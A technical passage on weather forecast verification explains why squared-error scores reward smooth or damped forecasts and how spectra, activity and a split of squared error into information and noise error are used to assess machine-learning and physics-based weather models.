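Forecasting centres use both operations. ECMWF (2015) explains that correcting medium-range forecasts by regression on past errors mostly damps the anomalies, because few of the errors at that range are systematic. Averaging an ensemble damps them more skilfully, because it shrinks the least predictable features the most. ECMWF therefore recommends fitting the regression to forecasts for about one day ahead, where it mainly corrects systematic errors, and applying it to every ensemble member at all lead times.

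### Power spectra

The second and fourth forecasts in the table have the same λ, R and MSE, although one is damped and the other has lost all its detail and part of the broad pattern. Their power spectra differ. A power spectrum shows how much of a map's variance comes from features of each size. To calculate it, analysts write the map as a sum of waves and add up the squared amplitudes at each wavenumber, roughly the number of waves that fit around the globe. At wavenumber 100, for example, the waves are about 400 km long. Damping lowers the whole spectrum by the same proportion, while smoothing mainly lowers the small-scale end.

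*Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) splits the MSE of a global map into a sum of separate MSEs, one for each wavenumber. Each wavenumber has its own amplitude ratio and correlation, which the paper calls coherence. The MSE at each scale is therefore lowest when the amplitude ratio equals the coherence. To minimise MSE, a forecast should keep large waves, which are fairly predictable, close to full amplitude and shrink small ones, increasingly so at longer lead times. In the example where the detail has a correlation of 0.45, shrinking it to 45% of its amplitude gives an MSE of 0.40 and an R of 0.78, both better than keeping the detail at full amplitude or removing it.

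Machine-learning models trained to minimise MSE also smooth their forecasts. Subich and colleagues tracked features about 400 km across during the training of a coarse version of GraphCast. The amplitude ratio and the coherence soon became similar and stayed so. The model first smoothed these features heavily, although it had not been explicitly programmed to, then partly restored them as it predicted them better.

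### Pangu-Weather and the filtered physics model

Critics of the first machine-learning weather models suspected that smoothing explained much of their success. Bonavita (2023), in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, tested this on Pangu-Weather. Huawei had trained that model on absolute error, for which the best forecast is the median of the possible outcomes, so the incentive to smooth is similar to that under squared error.

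ECMWF's physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), had almost the same power spectrum at every lead time. Pangu-Weather had too little power at wavelengths below about 500 to 700 km, and most of the loss occurred in the first 24 hours. Its five-and-a-half-day forecast for Typhoon Doksuri in July 2023 had a central pressure of 986 hPa, while the IFS forecast 957 hPa and the actual pressure was 944 hPa (lower means stronger). Over a few sampled days that September, Pangu-Weather's vertical air movements over the sea were about 40% weaker than those in a physics model with the same grid spacing. This is a more serious fault than slight blurring, because rising air produces clouds and rain.

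Pangu-Weather's forecasts differed from the mean of ECMWF's ensemble. At lead times of 12 to 24 hours they had less small-scale power than the mean, and at five days they had more power in larger weather systems. Their RMSE from day 3 to day 10 was slightly better than that of the single physics forecast but clearly worse than the ensemble mean's. Bonavita concluded that reduced variability explained at least part of the good scores, but left open whether it was the main reason. A later version of the study, *On Some Limitations of Current Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (2024), also covered GraphCast and Nvidia's FourCastNet.

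A more direct test is to smooth the physics model's forecasts and see whether they then score as well as the machine-learning ones. Bonavita (2024), in *On the potential and limitations of ML forecast models*, calculated how much power the machine-learning models had at each scale relative to the physics model, filtered the physics forecasts to match, and scored them again. The filter helped little for geopotential and temperature, so the machine-learning models must have had other advantages there. For wind and humidity, which vary more at small scales, Bonavita attributed the machine-learning models' skill largely to "intelligent smoothing".

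The filter probably underestimates how much smoothing contributes, because it shrinks features of a given size by the same factor every day. A trained network can smooth an uncertain storm heavily and leave a predictable one sharp. But to do this, the network must estimate well which features are uncertain, which is also a forecasting skill.

### ECMWF's accuracy-activity plots and FuXi

ECMWF began showing accuracy and activity together for the machine-learning models it runs. *Accuracy versus activity* (Ben Bouallègue, 2024) plots them with one axis comparing a forecast's anomaly correlation with that of the physics-based control forecast, and the other comparing its activity with that of the analysis. Each model is shown as a line from day 1 to day 10. An ideal model would gain accuracy without losing activity.

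For geopotential at 500 hPa, all the machine-learning models had less activity than the analysis, and most had better correlations than the control, especially at longer lead times. FuXi, a model from Fudan University, stood out because after day 5 it had gained a lot of accuracy but lost a lot of activity, much like the ensemble mean. ECMWF removed FuXi from its public charts because "delivering something like the ensemble mean has limited value for users", who already had the ensemble mean itself. Users could still run FuXi themselves.

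This plot measures accuracy by anomaly correlation, not RMSE. If FuXi had only damped its forecasts, its correlation would not have risen. The gain must have come from removing unpredictable features, predicting the rest better, or both, and the plot can't separate the two effects.

A model can also have the wrong spectrum without being too smooth. By day 6, FuXi and Microsoft's Aurora had lost power at small scales, but one version of FourCastNet had gained it, which is physically unrealistic. Activity adds up the variance at all scales, so excess noise at one scale could offset a deficit at another, and the spectrum is a useful check even when λ is close to 1.

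### Changing the training score

If the smoothing comes from the training score, a different score should reduce it. Subich and colleagues changed the MSE term that comes from imperfect correlation, 2σfσo(1 − R). For each wavenumber, they replaced σfσo with the larger of the two variances, so shrinking the forecast no longer reduces this term. With R = 0.6, the full-amplitude forecast in Yang's table still scores 0.80, but the damped one now scores 0.96 instead of 0.64.

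They retrained GraphCast briefly with this score. The original model's five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of their power at a wavelength of 1,250 km, which they took as its effective resolution. The retrained model never lost that much at any scale, but it had slightly too much power below 160 km, so they used that as its effective resolution. The two figures measure different faults, so the improvement is less clear-cut than they suggest. It is clearer for tropical cyclones from June to September 2022. The retrained model predicted their positions as well as the original did, without the original's growing tendency to make them too weak.

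Another approach is to train an ensemble. The usual score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is lower for better forecasts. In the version for two members, x₁ and x₂, with outcome y, it is

½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

The storm in the section on squared error leaves either 0 or 10 mm of rain with equal chances. If both members forecast the mean of 5 mm, the score is always 5. If each independently forecasts 0 or 10 mm with equal chances, the first part of the score still averages 5, but the second part subtracts an average of 2.5, so the expected score is 2.5. Realistic members now do better than two copies of the mean.

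Developers usually calculate CRPS at each grid point separately, so an ensemble can score well with the right range of values at every point even if the pattern between neighbouring points is wrong. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026) compared twelve training scores in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* and found that ordinary CRPS controlled small-scale variability poorly. Scores that treated different spatial scales separately gave more realistic spectra, and the weight given to each scale mattered at least as much as the exact method. The models were small and trained for a short time, so larger ones may behave differently.

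### How current models stand

ECMWF's machine-learning system, the AIFS, has a single-forecast version trained on squared error and an ensemble version trained on CRPS. According to *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, the ensemble members don't show the smoothing seen in the single-forecast version and have about as much activity as the physics model. On 12 May 2026, ECMWF introduced a second version of the ensemble system, trained on a score that covers several spatial scales.

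The single-forecast version was upgraded on the same day and still shows the trade-off. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) report more activity but slightly worse RMSE and anomaly correlation, and consider the new version more useful anyway. The old and new versions started from different analyses, and each was scored against its own, so it is hard to know how much of the decline came from the extra activity. In *Implementation of AIFS v2*, Clare, Hahner and colleagues describe the forecasts as only "partially less smooth" than before. They also found more realistic vertical air movements, which the usual scores did not directly reflect.

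The contrast is larger for rainfall. In *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*, McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) compared a climate model trained on MSE with a successor trained on CRPS and a score for each spatial scale. At wavelengths of about 220 to 400 km, the older model produced 36% of the rainfall power found in its reference data, and the new one produced 86%. The new model also predicted the right number of days with more than 100 mm of rain. The two models also differ in architecture and time step, but a variant of the new model with the old six-hour step kept 94% of the power, so the longer step does not explain the gain. Global temperatures in the new model still varied too little from year to year.

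Forecasts with realistic spectra can still underestimate extremes. When Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm of rain in 24 hours to the southern Alps in April 2025, both of ECMWF's ensembles forecast too little, and the machine-learning ensemble was further off. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, suggest that a likely reason is its coarser grid spacing of about 30 km, compared with 9 km for the physics model. ECMWF also warns that some windstorms are weaker in the machine-learning ensemble.

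Researchers are now studying the trade-off scale by scale. *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models* (2026) compares a model trained on MSE with one trained on a score that separates features by size and location. The MSE model generally had slightly lower RMSE at individual points. The other model generally had better probabilistic scores, especially for wind, when the verification allowed for small position errors. It also lost less power at intermediate scales. In *Scale-dependent analysis of the accuracy-activity trade-off in AI weather forecasts*, Seegebrecht (2026) outlines a similar comparison of global forecasts from several weather services, to examine whether models look better when the verification score resembles the training score.

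Some smoothing may come from a network's design rather than its training score. In *Learning to Advect*, Pereira, Gaudreault and colleagues (2026) tested networks on moving a simple blob across a global grid. Conventional networks with about 45,000 adjustable parameters failed once the distance exceeded their built-in reach. A layer that carries features along with the flow kept the blob's shape with 20 parameters. A full weather model built on this idea was competitive in accuracy and had more realistic activity than several leading models. If part of the smoothing is a design fault, developers can remove that part without making the forecasts less accurate.

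### When a smooth forecast is the right one

A smooth forecast is right for users whose losses grow with the square of the error. At R = 0.6, the damped forecast in Yang's table would reduce their average loss by 20% compared with the full-amplitude one. In its guide, ECMWF considers a lack of variability bad in a weather model but good in a single-valued forecast that a centre has processed for the public.

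The same forecast could be useless to someone who needs warnings of extremes. Suppose daily values follow a normal distribution and a warning is issued when the forecast is more than two observed standard deviations above the mean. Observed values exceed that threshold on about eight days a year. With R = 0.6, a full-amplitude forecast exceeds it about as often, and about a quarter of its warnings are correct. The forecast damped to 60% exceeds it only about once in six years.

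If the forecast has only been damped, the user can lower the warning threshold by the same 40% and get exactly the same warnings as from the full-amplitude forecast. Smoothing is harder to undo, because rescaling cannot turn a broad, shallow depression back into a compact storm. A user who sees only the smooth map may not realise that a violent storm was possible.

An ensemble can serve both kinds of user, because its mean suits the user with squared losses and its members show how strong the storm could be. In the example with the broad pattern and the detail, the full-amplitude forecast is like one member, and the broad pattern alone is like the mean of a very large ensemble. The single member's RMSE would be 41% higher than the mean's, even if the ensemble represented the uncertainty perfectly.

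## Splitting squared error into missing signal and noise

RMSE can fall because a model predicts the weather better, or only because its forecasts vary less. To separate these causes, Feng, Toth and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble forecasting*, divided each forecast anomaly into a part along the observed anomaly and a part at right angles to it. Bonavita and Geer revised the method in their 2025 memorandum and then in a journal paper, which they summarise in *Separating the signal from the noise* (2026).

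### Information error and noise error

The Taylor diagram makes the split easy to see. With all lengths divided by the observed standard deviation, the observations are at 1 on the horizontal axis, and the forecast has a horizontal coordinate of λR and a vertical coordinate of λ√(1 − R²). The horizontal and vertical distances between the two points are

information error = |1 − λR|

noise error = λ√(1 − R²)

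By Pythagoras's theorem, their squares add up to the normalised MSE without the bias:

(1 − λR)² + λ²(1 − R²) = 1 + λ² − 2λR

Bonavita and Geer call λR the forecast information. It is the slope of the straight line that best predicts the forecast from the observation. For the runoff model of the Pitten River it is 0.77, so the information error is 0.23. For the ten daily temperatures it is 0.71, so when the temperature was 10 °C above its mean, the forecast was on average about 7 °C above its own mean. In degrees, those forecasts have an information error of 2.1 °C and a noise error of 2.2 °C. The squares, 4.4 and 5.0, add up to 9.4, which is the MSE of 10.0 minus the squared bias of 0.6.

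Feng and colleagues originally used the square of the forecast information, which is the same for R = 0.5 as for R = −0.5. With λ = 1, their formula for the squared error gives 1 in both cases, but the actual normalised MSE for R = −0.5 is 3. Bonavita and Geer therefore keep the sign, which matters at long lead times, when correlations can fall below zero by chance. They also use centred, area-weighted anomalies.

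They prefer the two errors to the forecast information itself because λR can exceed 1, so overshoots and undershoots cancel in an average. In their example, four forecasts with information of 0.99, 1.01, 0.98 and 1.02 average exactly 1, as if all four were perfect, while their average information error is 0.015.

ECMWF's software calculates the errors for each forecast and then averages them, so the squares of the averages don't add up exactly to the squared error. Similarly, averaging RMSEs over dates doesn't give the RMSE of the pooled dates. Bonavita and Geer report that the discrepancy is small in practice, especially for geopotential at 500 hPa.

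### Damping, smoothing and what counts as noise

The earlier example with a predictable broad pattern and unpredictable detail shows how the two errors respond to damping and smoothing.

| Forecast | λ | R | Information error | Noise error | Normalised MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad pattern and detail | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Both, damped to half amplitude | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
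| Broad pattern only | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Damping lowers the MSE from 1 to 0.75 but raises the information error from 0.50 to 0.75, because the forecast now contains less of the observed anomaly. Smoothing away the detail leaves the information error at 0.50 and cuts the noise error from 0.87 to 0.50. The MSE and the noise error fall in both cases, so only the information error shows that damping removed some of the signal.

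Damping raises the information error only if λR is already below 1. The tide forecast with double the correct amplitude has a λR of 2, so halving its amplitude lowers the information error from 1 to 0.

The name "noise error" is a little misleading, because missing detail and timing errors also add to it. A forecast of the broad pattern alone contains no false detail, yet its noise error is 0.50. The observed anomaly also includes detail, so the forecast points in a slightly different direction, and the missing detail adds equally to the information error and the noise error. The tide forecast that was an hour late has an information error of 0.13 and a noise error of 0.50, although nothing about it is random and moving it an hour earlier would make it perfect.

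Calculating the errors separately at each spatial scale would avoid the problem with missing detail. The forecast of the broad pattern would then have no information error or noise error at large scales. At small scales, its information error would be 1 and its noise error 0, which correctly describes a forecast with no detail. Seegebrecht, Wahl and colleagues (2026) derived a scale-by-scale version in *Leveraging scale dependent accuracy measures for a fair comparison* and have begun applying it to machine-learning and physics-based models.

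### Rescaling a forecast

Bonavita and Geer hope that monitoring information error will discourage developers from lowering RMSE by reducing activity. But a developer could game information error by increasing activity, since setting λ = 1/R makes that error zero for any positive R. At R = 0.5, this means doubling all the departures of a full-amplitude forecast, which raises the noise error to 1.73 and the normalised MSE from 1 to 3.

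Bonavita and Geer consider this kind of gaming unlikely because a model with unrealistically high activity would probably lose skill. That is plausible for a model that produces too many storms, but multiplying finished forecasts by a constant leaves their correlation unchanged. Even a 20% inflation would lower the information error from 0.50 to 0.40 while raising the MSE to 1.24. Judging forecasts by information error alone would reward this inflation, but the noise error would reveal it, and so would the activity, which Bonavita and Geer also recommend monitoring.

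Rescaling is a more serious problem for their interpretation of information error as a measure of statistical resolution, the ability of a forecasting system to sort occasions into groups with different outcomes. They contrast resolution with reliability, which for a single-valued forecast means that the weather matches the forecast on average. They say post-processing can correct poor reliability but cannot improve resolution.

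Doubling all forecast anomalies does not change the resolution. The days with a forecast of +3 °C become the days with a forecast of +6 °C, but they are still the same days with the same weather. Rescaling can change the information error, which falls from 0.75 to 0.50 when the damped forecast in the table is restored to full amplitude. Correlation is closer to a measure of resolution in this respect. Information error is better understood as the share of the observed anomaly that the forecast, as issued, fails to reproduce, which depends on both amplitude and predictive skill.

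More elaborate post-processing can also change forecast information. Inoue and Kawabata (2025), in *CNN-based Surface Temperature Forecasts with Ensemble Numerical Weather Prediction*, trained a neural network to turn the Japan Meteorological Agency's 40 km temperature forecasts into 5 km maps of central Japan. In tests on 2022, the network reduced the control forecast's RMSE by 46% on average and raised its forecast information. The network left the information roughly unchanged when applied to a model with a 20 km grid.

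The formula for forecast information in their paper divides by the forecast variance instead of the observed variance. This is probably a misprint, because their ensemble means lose information as they lose activity, whereas dividing by a shrinking forecast variance would tend to raise the figure. Most post-processing learns from past observations, so the link with resolution is hard to defend by arguing that the network used them to add new knowledge about local terrain.

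### The ensemble mean and the unperturbed forecast

Bonavita and Geer compared the control forecast of the ECMWF ensemble with the ensemble mean and six of the 50 perturbed members, using forecasts of 500 hPa geopotential from 1 October 2023 to 20 January 2024. Ten days ahead in the northern hemisphere, the ensemble mean had a smaller error than the control and a higher correlation, above 0.7 against about 0.6. But its forecast information was lower, at 549 m²/s² against 626 m²/s² for the control, equivalent to about 56 and 64 m of height.

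From day 5 to day 10 in the northern extratropics, the control's advantage in information error was equivalent to about 18 to 24 hours of lead time. Bonavita and Geer concluded that the control has "higher fundamental forecast skill" and that the ensemble mean scores better on the usual measures because it has less activity and noise.

Feng and colleagues had found much the same in the US ensemble, which had 20 perturbed members. In 180 forecasts of 500 hPa height from December 2017 to February 2018, both the members and the mean lost about 18 hours of information relative to the control. They attribute this to the many ways a weather map can be wrong, which they estimate at about 33 independent directions for this variable in the northern extratropics. With so many directions, a random change to the starting state is nearly at right angles to the actual error, so it almost always adds to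 the error instead of correcting it. Up to day 3.5, even the best member typically had a larger error than the control. The same happened when they treated one member as the truth, which suggests that faults in the model are not the cause.

This is good evidence that the control is better than a single perturbed member. The comparison with the ensemble mean is harder to interpret. Bonavita and Geer found that the mean has the same information error as the members, and say this is to be expected because post-processing cannot increase resolution, but there is a simpler reason. Forecast information is the covariance of forecast and observation divided by the observed variance, so the information in an average of forecasts equals the average of their information. As long as no member's information exceeds 1, the information error of the mean also equals the average of the members' information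 errors. This would hold for any such ensemble, regardless of how much averaging improved the correlation.

We can roughly estimate how much amplitude matters by assuming that the control had full amplitude and a correlation of 0.6. Bonavita and Geer found that the ensemble mean had almost exactly the amplitude that minimises squared error, λ = R. The ratio of 549 to 626 then implies a correlation of 0.73 for the mean, consistent with the value above 0.7 that they reported.

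| Forecast at day 10 (reconstructed) | λ | R | Information error | Noise error | Normalised MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Ensemble mean, enlarged to full amplitude | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Enlarging the ensemble mean's anomalies by 38% would give it lower information and noise errors than the control, although it would still be a smooth map without realistic storms. The control's lead in information depends on the amplitude of the mean, so it is weak evidence of more fundamental skill.

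The reconstruction suggests that a user whose losses grow with the square of the error would do better with the ensemble mean than with the control. Even after ideal linear correction, the control would have a normalised MSE of 0.64, compared with 0.47 for the ensemble mean. Feng and colleagues argue that any rational user would benefit more from the control than from the ensemble. However, they also note that their information measure and the squared correlation are interchangeable only for forecasts with the same variance, a condition the ensemble mean does not meet.

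Their more practical suggestion is to filter the noise out of the control statistically, which would take a fraction of the computation an ensemble needs. This would probably also raise the control's correlation, but experiments would be needed to show whether it would rise as far as the ensemble mean's.

### GraphCast and ECMWF's physics model

Bonavita and Geer also compared GraphCast with ECMWF's operational physics-based forecasts from March 2024 to February 2025. GraphCast had the lower RMSE for geopotential at 500 hPa in the tropics and in the extratropics of both hemispheres. Its activity was realistic but declined with lead time. GraphCast also had the lower information error, and its advantage amounted to about 12 hours of lead time.

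For 2-metre temperature, GraphCast had a lower RMSE than the physics model, but the physics model had a similar or lower information error. Bonavita and Geer report the same for 10-metre wind and sea-level pressure. They conclude that GraphCast's lower activity contributes significantly to its better RMSE and anomaly correlation for these surface variables.

The geopotential result is more secure. GraphCast had the lower information error despite its declining activity, so damping cannot explain its lead. For the surface variables, the physics model may have had the lower information error partly because its forecasts were more active. As with the ensemble mean, a forecast can have a higher correlation and still have a higher information error. Damping also cannot explain any advantage GraphCast had in anomaly correlation, as with FuXi. Rescaling the forecasts to the same activity and comparing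 them again would show whether the physics model's result depends on amplitude.

### Three changes to the physics model

The split may be most useful for testing new versions of one model, where differences in RMSE are often small. Bonavita and Geer give three examples from ECMWF, each tested over a northern winter.

| Change | Test period | RMSE | Activity | Information error | Noise error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
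| Less vertical mixing in the stratosphere | Dec 2020 – Feb 2021 | mixed | higher | little worse | worse |
| Modified time-stepping | Dec 2021 – Feb 2022 | better | lower | worse in places | better |
| Extra satellite data | Dec 2022 – Feb 2023 | better | about the same | better | better |

The first change reduced vertical diffusion, the mixing of air between layers, above the troposphere. The model's formulas for this mixing came from observations near the ground and made the mixing too strong higher up, which weakened the contrasts in wind and temperature. Reducing it improved wind forecasts in the tropics, but RMSE rose in parts of the extratropics. Almost all of that rise came from the noise error, because the more active forecasts put some of their extra variability in the wrong places. A developer looking only at RMSE might have rejected a change that made the model more realistic.

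The second change was to how the model steps forward in time. The standard scheme weights the start and end of each step equally, and the new one gave slightly more weight to the end, which suppresses false waves. RMSE improved in the stratosphere, but activity fell, and the information error rose in parts of the southern stratosphere. The information error should have stayed about the same if the scheme had removed only false waves unrelated to the real weather, so it probably weakened some real features too. Bonavita and Geer say that the increase needs further investigation, although the change also brought the model's short-range forecasts closer to satellite observations of the stratosphere.

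The third experiment added data from ATMS, a microwave instrument on US polar-orbiting satellites. Both errors fell while activity barely changed, so damping cannot explain the improvement. But the forecasts were compared with ECMWF's analysis, and Bonavita and Geer warn that this can mislead when the observing system changes, because new observations can alter the activity of the analysis. They would prefer to compare forecasts with independent observations in such cases.

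They also point out that systematic errors affect both measures. They recommend using the split with other scores, and accept that total error will always matter most to forecast users.

### Testing for smoothing beyond 30 days

The split has also helped in a dispute about how far ahead the weather can be predicted. Meteorologists have long put the limit for single forecasts at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, looked for starting states from which GraphCast would do much better. They ran the model from a reanalysis, compared its forecast with the weather over the following weeks, and repeatedly adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. Because the method uses the later weather, it shows that such starting states exist but not how to find them in time for a real forecast.

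Across 732 start times in 2020, adjusting the starting states cut the ten-day squared error by 86% on average. For a subset of 61 dates, Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting states to fit 32 days of weather. The anomaly correlation for 500 hPa height then stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days and remained statistically significant until day 33.

Since the procedure minimised squared error, it might have found starting states that merely led to smoother forecasts. To check, Vonich and Hakim calculated the information error, noise error and activity for four variables: 500 hPa height, temperature at 2 metres, wind near the jet stream, and humidity about 3 km up. The adjusted forecasts had much lower information errors than the unadjusted ones, and for most variables their activity stayed close to that of the reanalysis, though humidity was smoothed the most.

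They also needed a no-skill benchmark. Climatology has a normalised information error of 1, which is too easy to beat by chance in a small sample, so they instead took the lowest correlation that was significant at the 1% level, 0.32, and assumed full amplitude. This gave benchmarks of 0.68 for the information error and 0.95 for the noise error.

The test is convincing for most of the forecast period. Damping would have raised the information error, and smoothing away unpredictable features would have left it unchanged, so a large fall means that the forecasts reproduced more of the observed anomalies. The test is weaker after days 25 to 30 because GraphCast became too active, probably due to instability in very long runs. At a correlation of 0.32, a forecast that is 25% too active has an information error of 0.60, which is comfortably better than the benchmark even though the forecast has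 no extra skill. The anomaly correlation is safer evidence at that range because excess amplitude doesn't affect it.

Ruling out smoothing doesn't show whether the new starting states were closer to the real atmosphere or just compensated for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim used them in Pangu-Weather, the average reduction in error peaked at 21% on day 4, compared with 62% for GraphCast at the same lead time.

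A follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), investigated this. The researchers left the starting state alone and slightly adjusted GraphCast's internal parameters for each forecast, which brought a similar improvement. They then adjusted both, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The gap between the two models' average error reductions shrank from 64% to 10%, while GraphCast's forecasts improved about as much as before. The original adjusted starting states were therefore probably correcting partly for error in GraphCast itself.

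## The argument for reporting several scores, and the objections

Vonich and Hakim could not have told from RMSE alone whether their adjusted forecasts were better or merely smoother. The general argument for reporting several scores is that forecast quality depends on the whole joint distribution of forecasts and observations, any single number leaves out most of that distribution, and readers differ in which errors matter most to them. If all three premises hold, a report should combine scores that leave out different information.

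The first premise comes from Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*. A joint distribution states how often each combination of forecast and observation occurs. This one covers 100 nights:

| | Frost | No frost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of frost | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Forecast of no frost | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Murphy and Winkler split such a distribution in two ways, one starting from the forecasts and the other from the weather. In the first, frost followed 75% of the frost forecasts, and the forecaster predicted frost on 20% of nights. In the second, the forecaster predicted 60% of the frosts, and frost occurred on 25% of nights. A gardener who has just heard a frost forecast needs the 75%, while a developer who wants to know what fraction of frosts a model misses needs the 60%. For temperatures or river flows, the slopes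 R/λ and λR from the earlier sections serve the same two purposes.

This forecaster was right on 85 nights. A second forecaster who predicted all 25 frosts but gave 15 false alarms would also be right on 85. If we code frost as 1 and no frost as 0, both have an MSE of 0.15. But suppose protecting plants for a night costs 1 unit and a missed frost costs 10. Relying on the first forecaster then costs 120 units, 20 for protection and 100 for missed frosts, while relying on the second costs 40. If a missed frost costs only 1.5 units, the totals are 35 and 40, and the first forecaster is the better choice.

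Mayer and Yang (2024) report in *Potential root mean square error skill score* that China's regional grids penalise errors in solar power forecasts under four different schemes, so the best forecast for one grid may not be the best for another.

The argument has limits. A reader who knows exactly how much harm each error does needs only one number, the average harm. The joint distribution also doesn't record the order of the pairs, yet five warm errors in a row may do more harm than five scattered through a month. Strictly speaking, the premises support publishing the forecasts and observations themselves, so that readers can work out the harm for their own uses. Reporting several scores is a compromise for readers who won't do that.

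Murphy (1995), in *The coefficients of correlation and determination as measures of performance*, applied similar reasoning to R and R². The paper concludes that these coefficients alone are not enough to judge firmly how good a forecast is, or which of two is better. It also discusses the weaknesses of any one-dimensional measure of overall performance, so it does not support using MSE alone either. *Evaluating Accuracy (or Error) Measures*, an INSEAD working paper, surveyed the major accuracy measures in forecasting and found that none was superior to all the others.

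### Which scores complement each other

A second score is useful only if readers could not have worked it out from the first. If a report already gives the MSE for a pool of cases, readers can work out the RMSE for the same pool. They can also work out a skill score based on MSE if they know the baseline's error.

Correlation passes the test, and many authors report it with normalised RMSE. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Nonlinear Lagrangian Data Assimilation Using Linear Stochastic Forecast Models*, used this pair to check how well they had reconstructed a flow from the paths of objects drifting in it. But forecasts with quite different faults can still have the same values of both scores:

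| Forecast | b/σo | λ | R | Normalised MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full amplitude | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Damped | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Slightly damped and too warm | +0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Slightly damped and too cold | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.40 |

Rearranging Murphy's formula shows why:

(λ − R)² + (b/σo)² = normalised MSE − (1 − R²)

MSE and R fix the right-hand side, which is 0.04 here. The left-hand side then describes a circle of radius 0.2, and every point on it is a different combination of amplitude and bias. The two scores therefore show how much error a linear correction could remove, but not what kind of correction the forecast needs. When the full-amplitude forecast is 10 °C above its mean, the observation is on average 8 °C above its own mean, compared with 13 °C for the damped forecast. The correction would therefore shrink the full-amplitude forecast's departures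 from the mean and stretch the damped forecast's.

Adding b and λ removes the ambiguity. b, λ and R, together with σo, are enough to calculate both the normalised MSE and the RMSE. RMSE is then redundant, although it saves readers some arithmetic and can expose mistakes. It is a poor substitute for one of the other three. Replacing λ with RMSE can leave two possible values of λ, as in the first two rows of the table, and replacing b with RMSE leaves readers unable to tell whether the forecast was too warm or too cold.

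These three statistics still miss some differences between forecasts. Suppose the temperature is 8 °C on four days and 12 °C on another four. One forecast is wrong by 1 °C every day, too warm on two days and too cold on two days in each group. Another is perfect on six days, but 2 °C too warm on one of the cold days and 2 °C too cold on another. Both have b = 0, λ = 1.12, R = 0.89 and an RMSE of 1 °C, but their mean absolute errors (MAE) are 1 °C and 0.5 °C respectively. Reporting MAE or a list of the largest errors therefore shows a difference that the standard set can't.

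The choice of score may matter less in practice than such examples suggest. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* reports a large empirical study that found only small discrepancies between measures in how they rank forecasting methods. But the study looked at average ranks, which can hide reversals in individual cases. MSE and correlation are also more likely to disagree when the forecasts being compared differ in amplitude, as those from physics-based weather models and some machine-learning ones do.

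### Choosing a winner and finding faults

People use scores to choose the best forecast and to find faults in forecasts, and these jobs need different properties. A score for choosing a winner should reflect how much errors harm the user, and it should be hard to improve without making the forecast more useful. A score for finding faults should respond to only one kind of error. It can be easy to manipulate, as long as nobody uses it to rank forecasts. For example, the amplitude ratio λ is good for detecting damping but a poor basis for a competition, because anyone can set it to 1 by multiplying all the anomalies by a constant.

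*Verification Handbook* (Tveter, 2022), written for the Norwegian Meteorological Institute, makes a similar distinction. It recommends comparing models with scores that reflect how probable the observations were according to the forecast. It recommends scatter plots and other "sanity checks" for spotting strange behaviour, but not for comparing models, because people can often manipulate these checks. Case studies of badly forecast weather are for finding problems that the usual scores miss.

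Tveter also wants forecasters to keep the old version of a model unless the new one verifies better, even if the new one has other advantages. ECMWF didn't follow that rule, at least for RMSE and anomaly correlation, when it introduced its more active single-forecast machine-learning model in May 2026. The decision may well have been right, but it implies that the centre used a criterion other than those two scores, and such a choice is more convincing if the developers name the criterion before they see the results.

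### One forecast and several targets

Some statisticians object that a forecaster who doesn't know which score will be used can't know what to forecast. The mean is best for squared error and the median for absolute error, so one number usually can't be best for both. Mayer and Yang cite Kolassa's view that it makes no sense to judge one set of point forecasts by several error measures.

Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset shows how confusing it can be to report several scores. Besides MSE and MAE, it used absolute percentage error, which divides the error by the outcome, and relative error, which divides it by the forecast. The statistician, the only one of the three forecasters who knew anything about the asset, did best on MSE. The pessimist's constant low forecast did best on MAE and percentage error, and the optimist's constant high forecast did best on relative error, with 0.87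 against the statistician's 0.97.

The problem also arises outside simulations. The US Census Bureau planned to judge its population estimates against the 2010 census with five measures, including RMSE and mean absolute percentage error. Gneiting called it impossible to design estimates that minimise both. Gneiting's paper still accepts using several measures if they all have the same target. If a competition uses scores with different targets, entrants should be able to submit a different forecast for each.

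By that test, MSE and correlation go together well. Let m be the conditional mean of an outcome Y, and let x be any other forecast that uses the same information. The difference Y − m is unpredictable from that information, so x has the same covariance with Y as with m. The correlation of x with Y is therefore

R = (correlation of x with m) × σm/σY

The correlation is highest when the forecast x is the conditional mean m, or a positive multiple of m plus a constant. Someone who forecasts m can therefore expect the lowest MSE, the highest correlation and no bias at the same time.

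The amplitude ratio is the exception, because the conditional mean has λ = σm/σY, which equals its own R and is less than 1 unless the forecast is perfect. A verifier who rewards both a low MSE and a λ of 1 is therefore rewarding two different forecasts. Reporting λ as a diagnostic avoids this conflict if readers know its ideal value, which is R for a forecast of the mean and 1 for a simulation or an ensemble member that should look like real weather.

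Mayer and Yang show how large the conflict between MSE and MAE can be. They used 32,400 sets of day-ahead forecasts for solar power, each from a different chain of physical models and covering a full year at 15-minute intervals. No set was best on both RMSE and MAE. Some sets formed a Pareto front, meaning that any set that beat one of them on one score did worse on the other.

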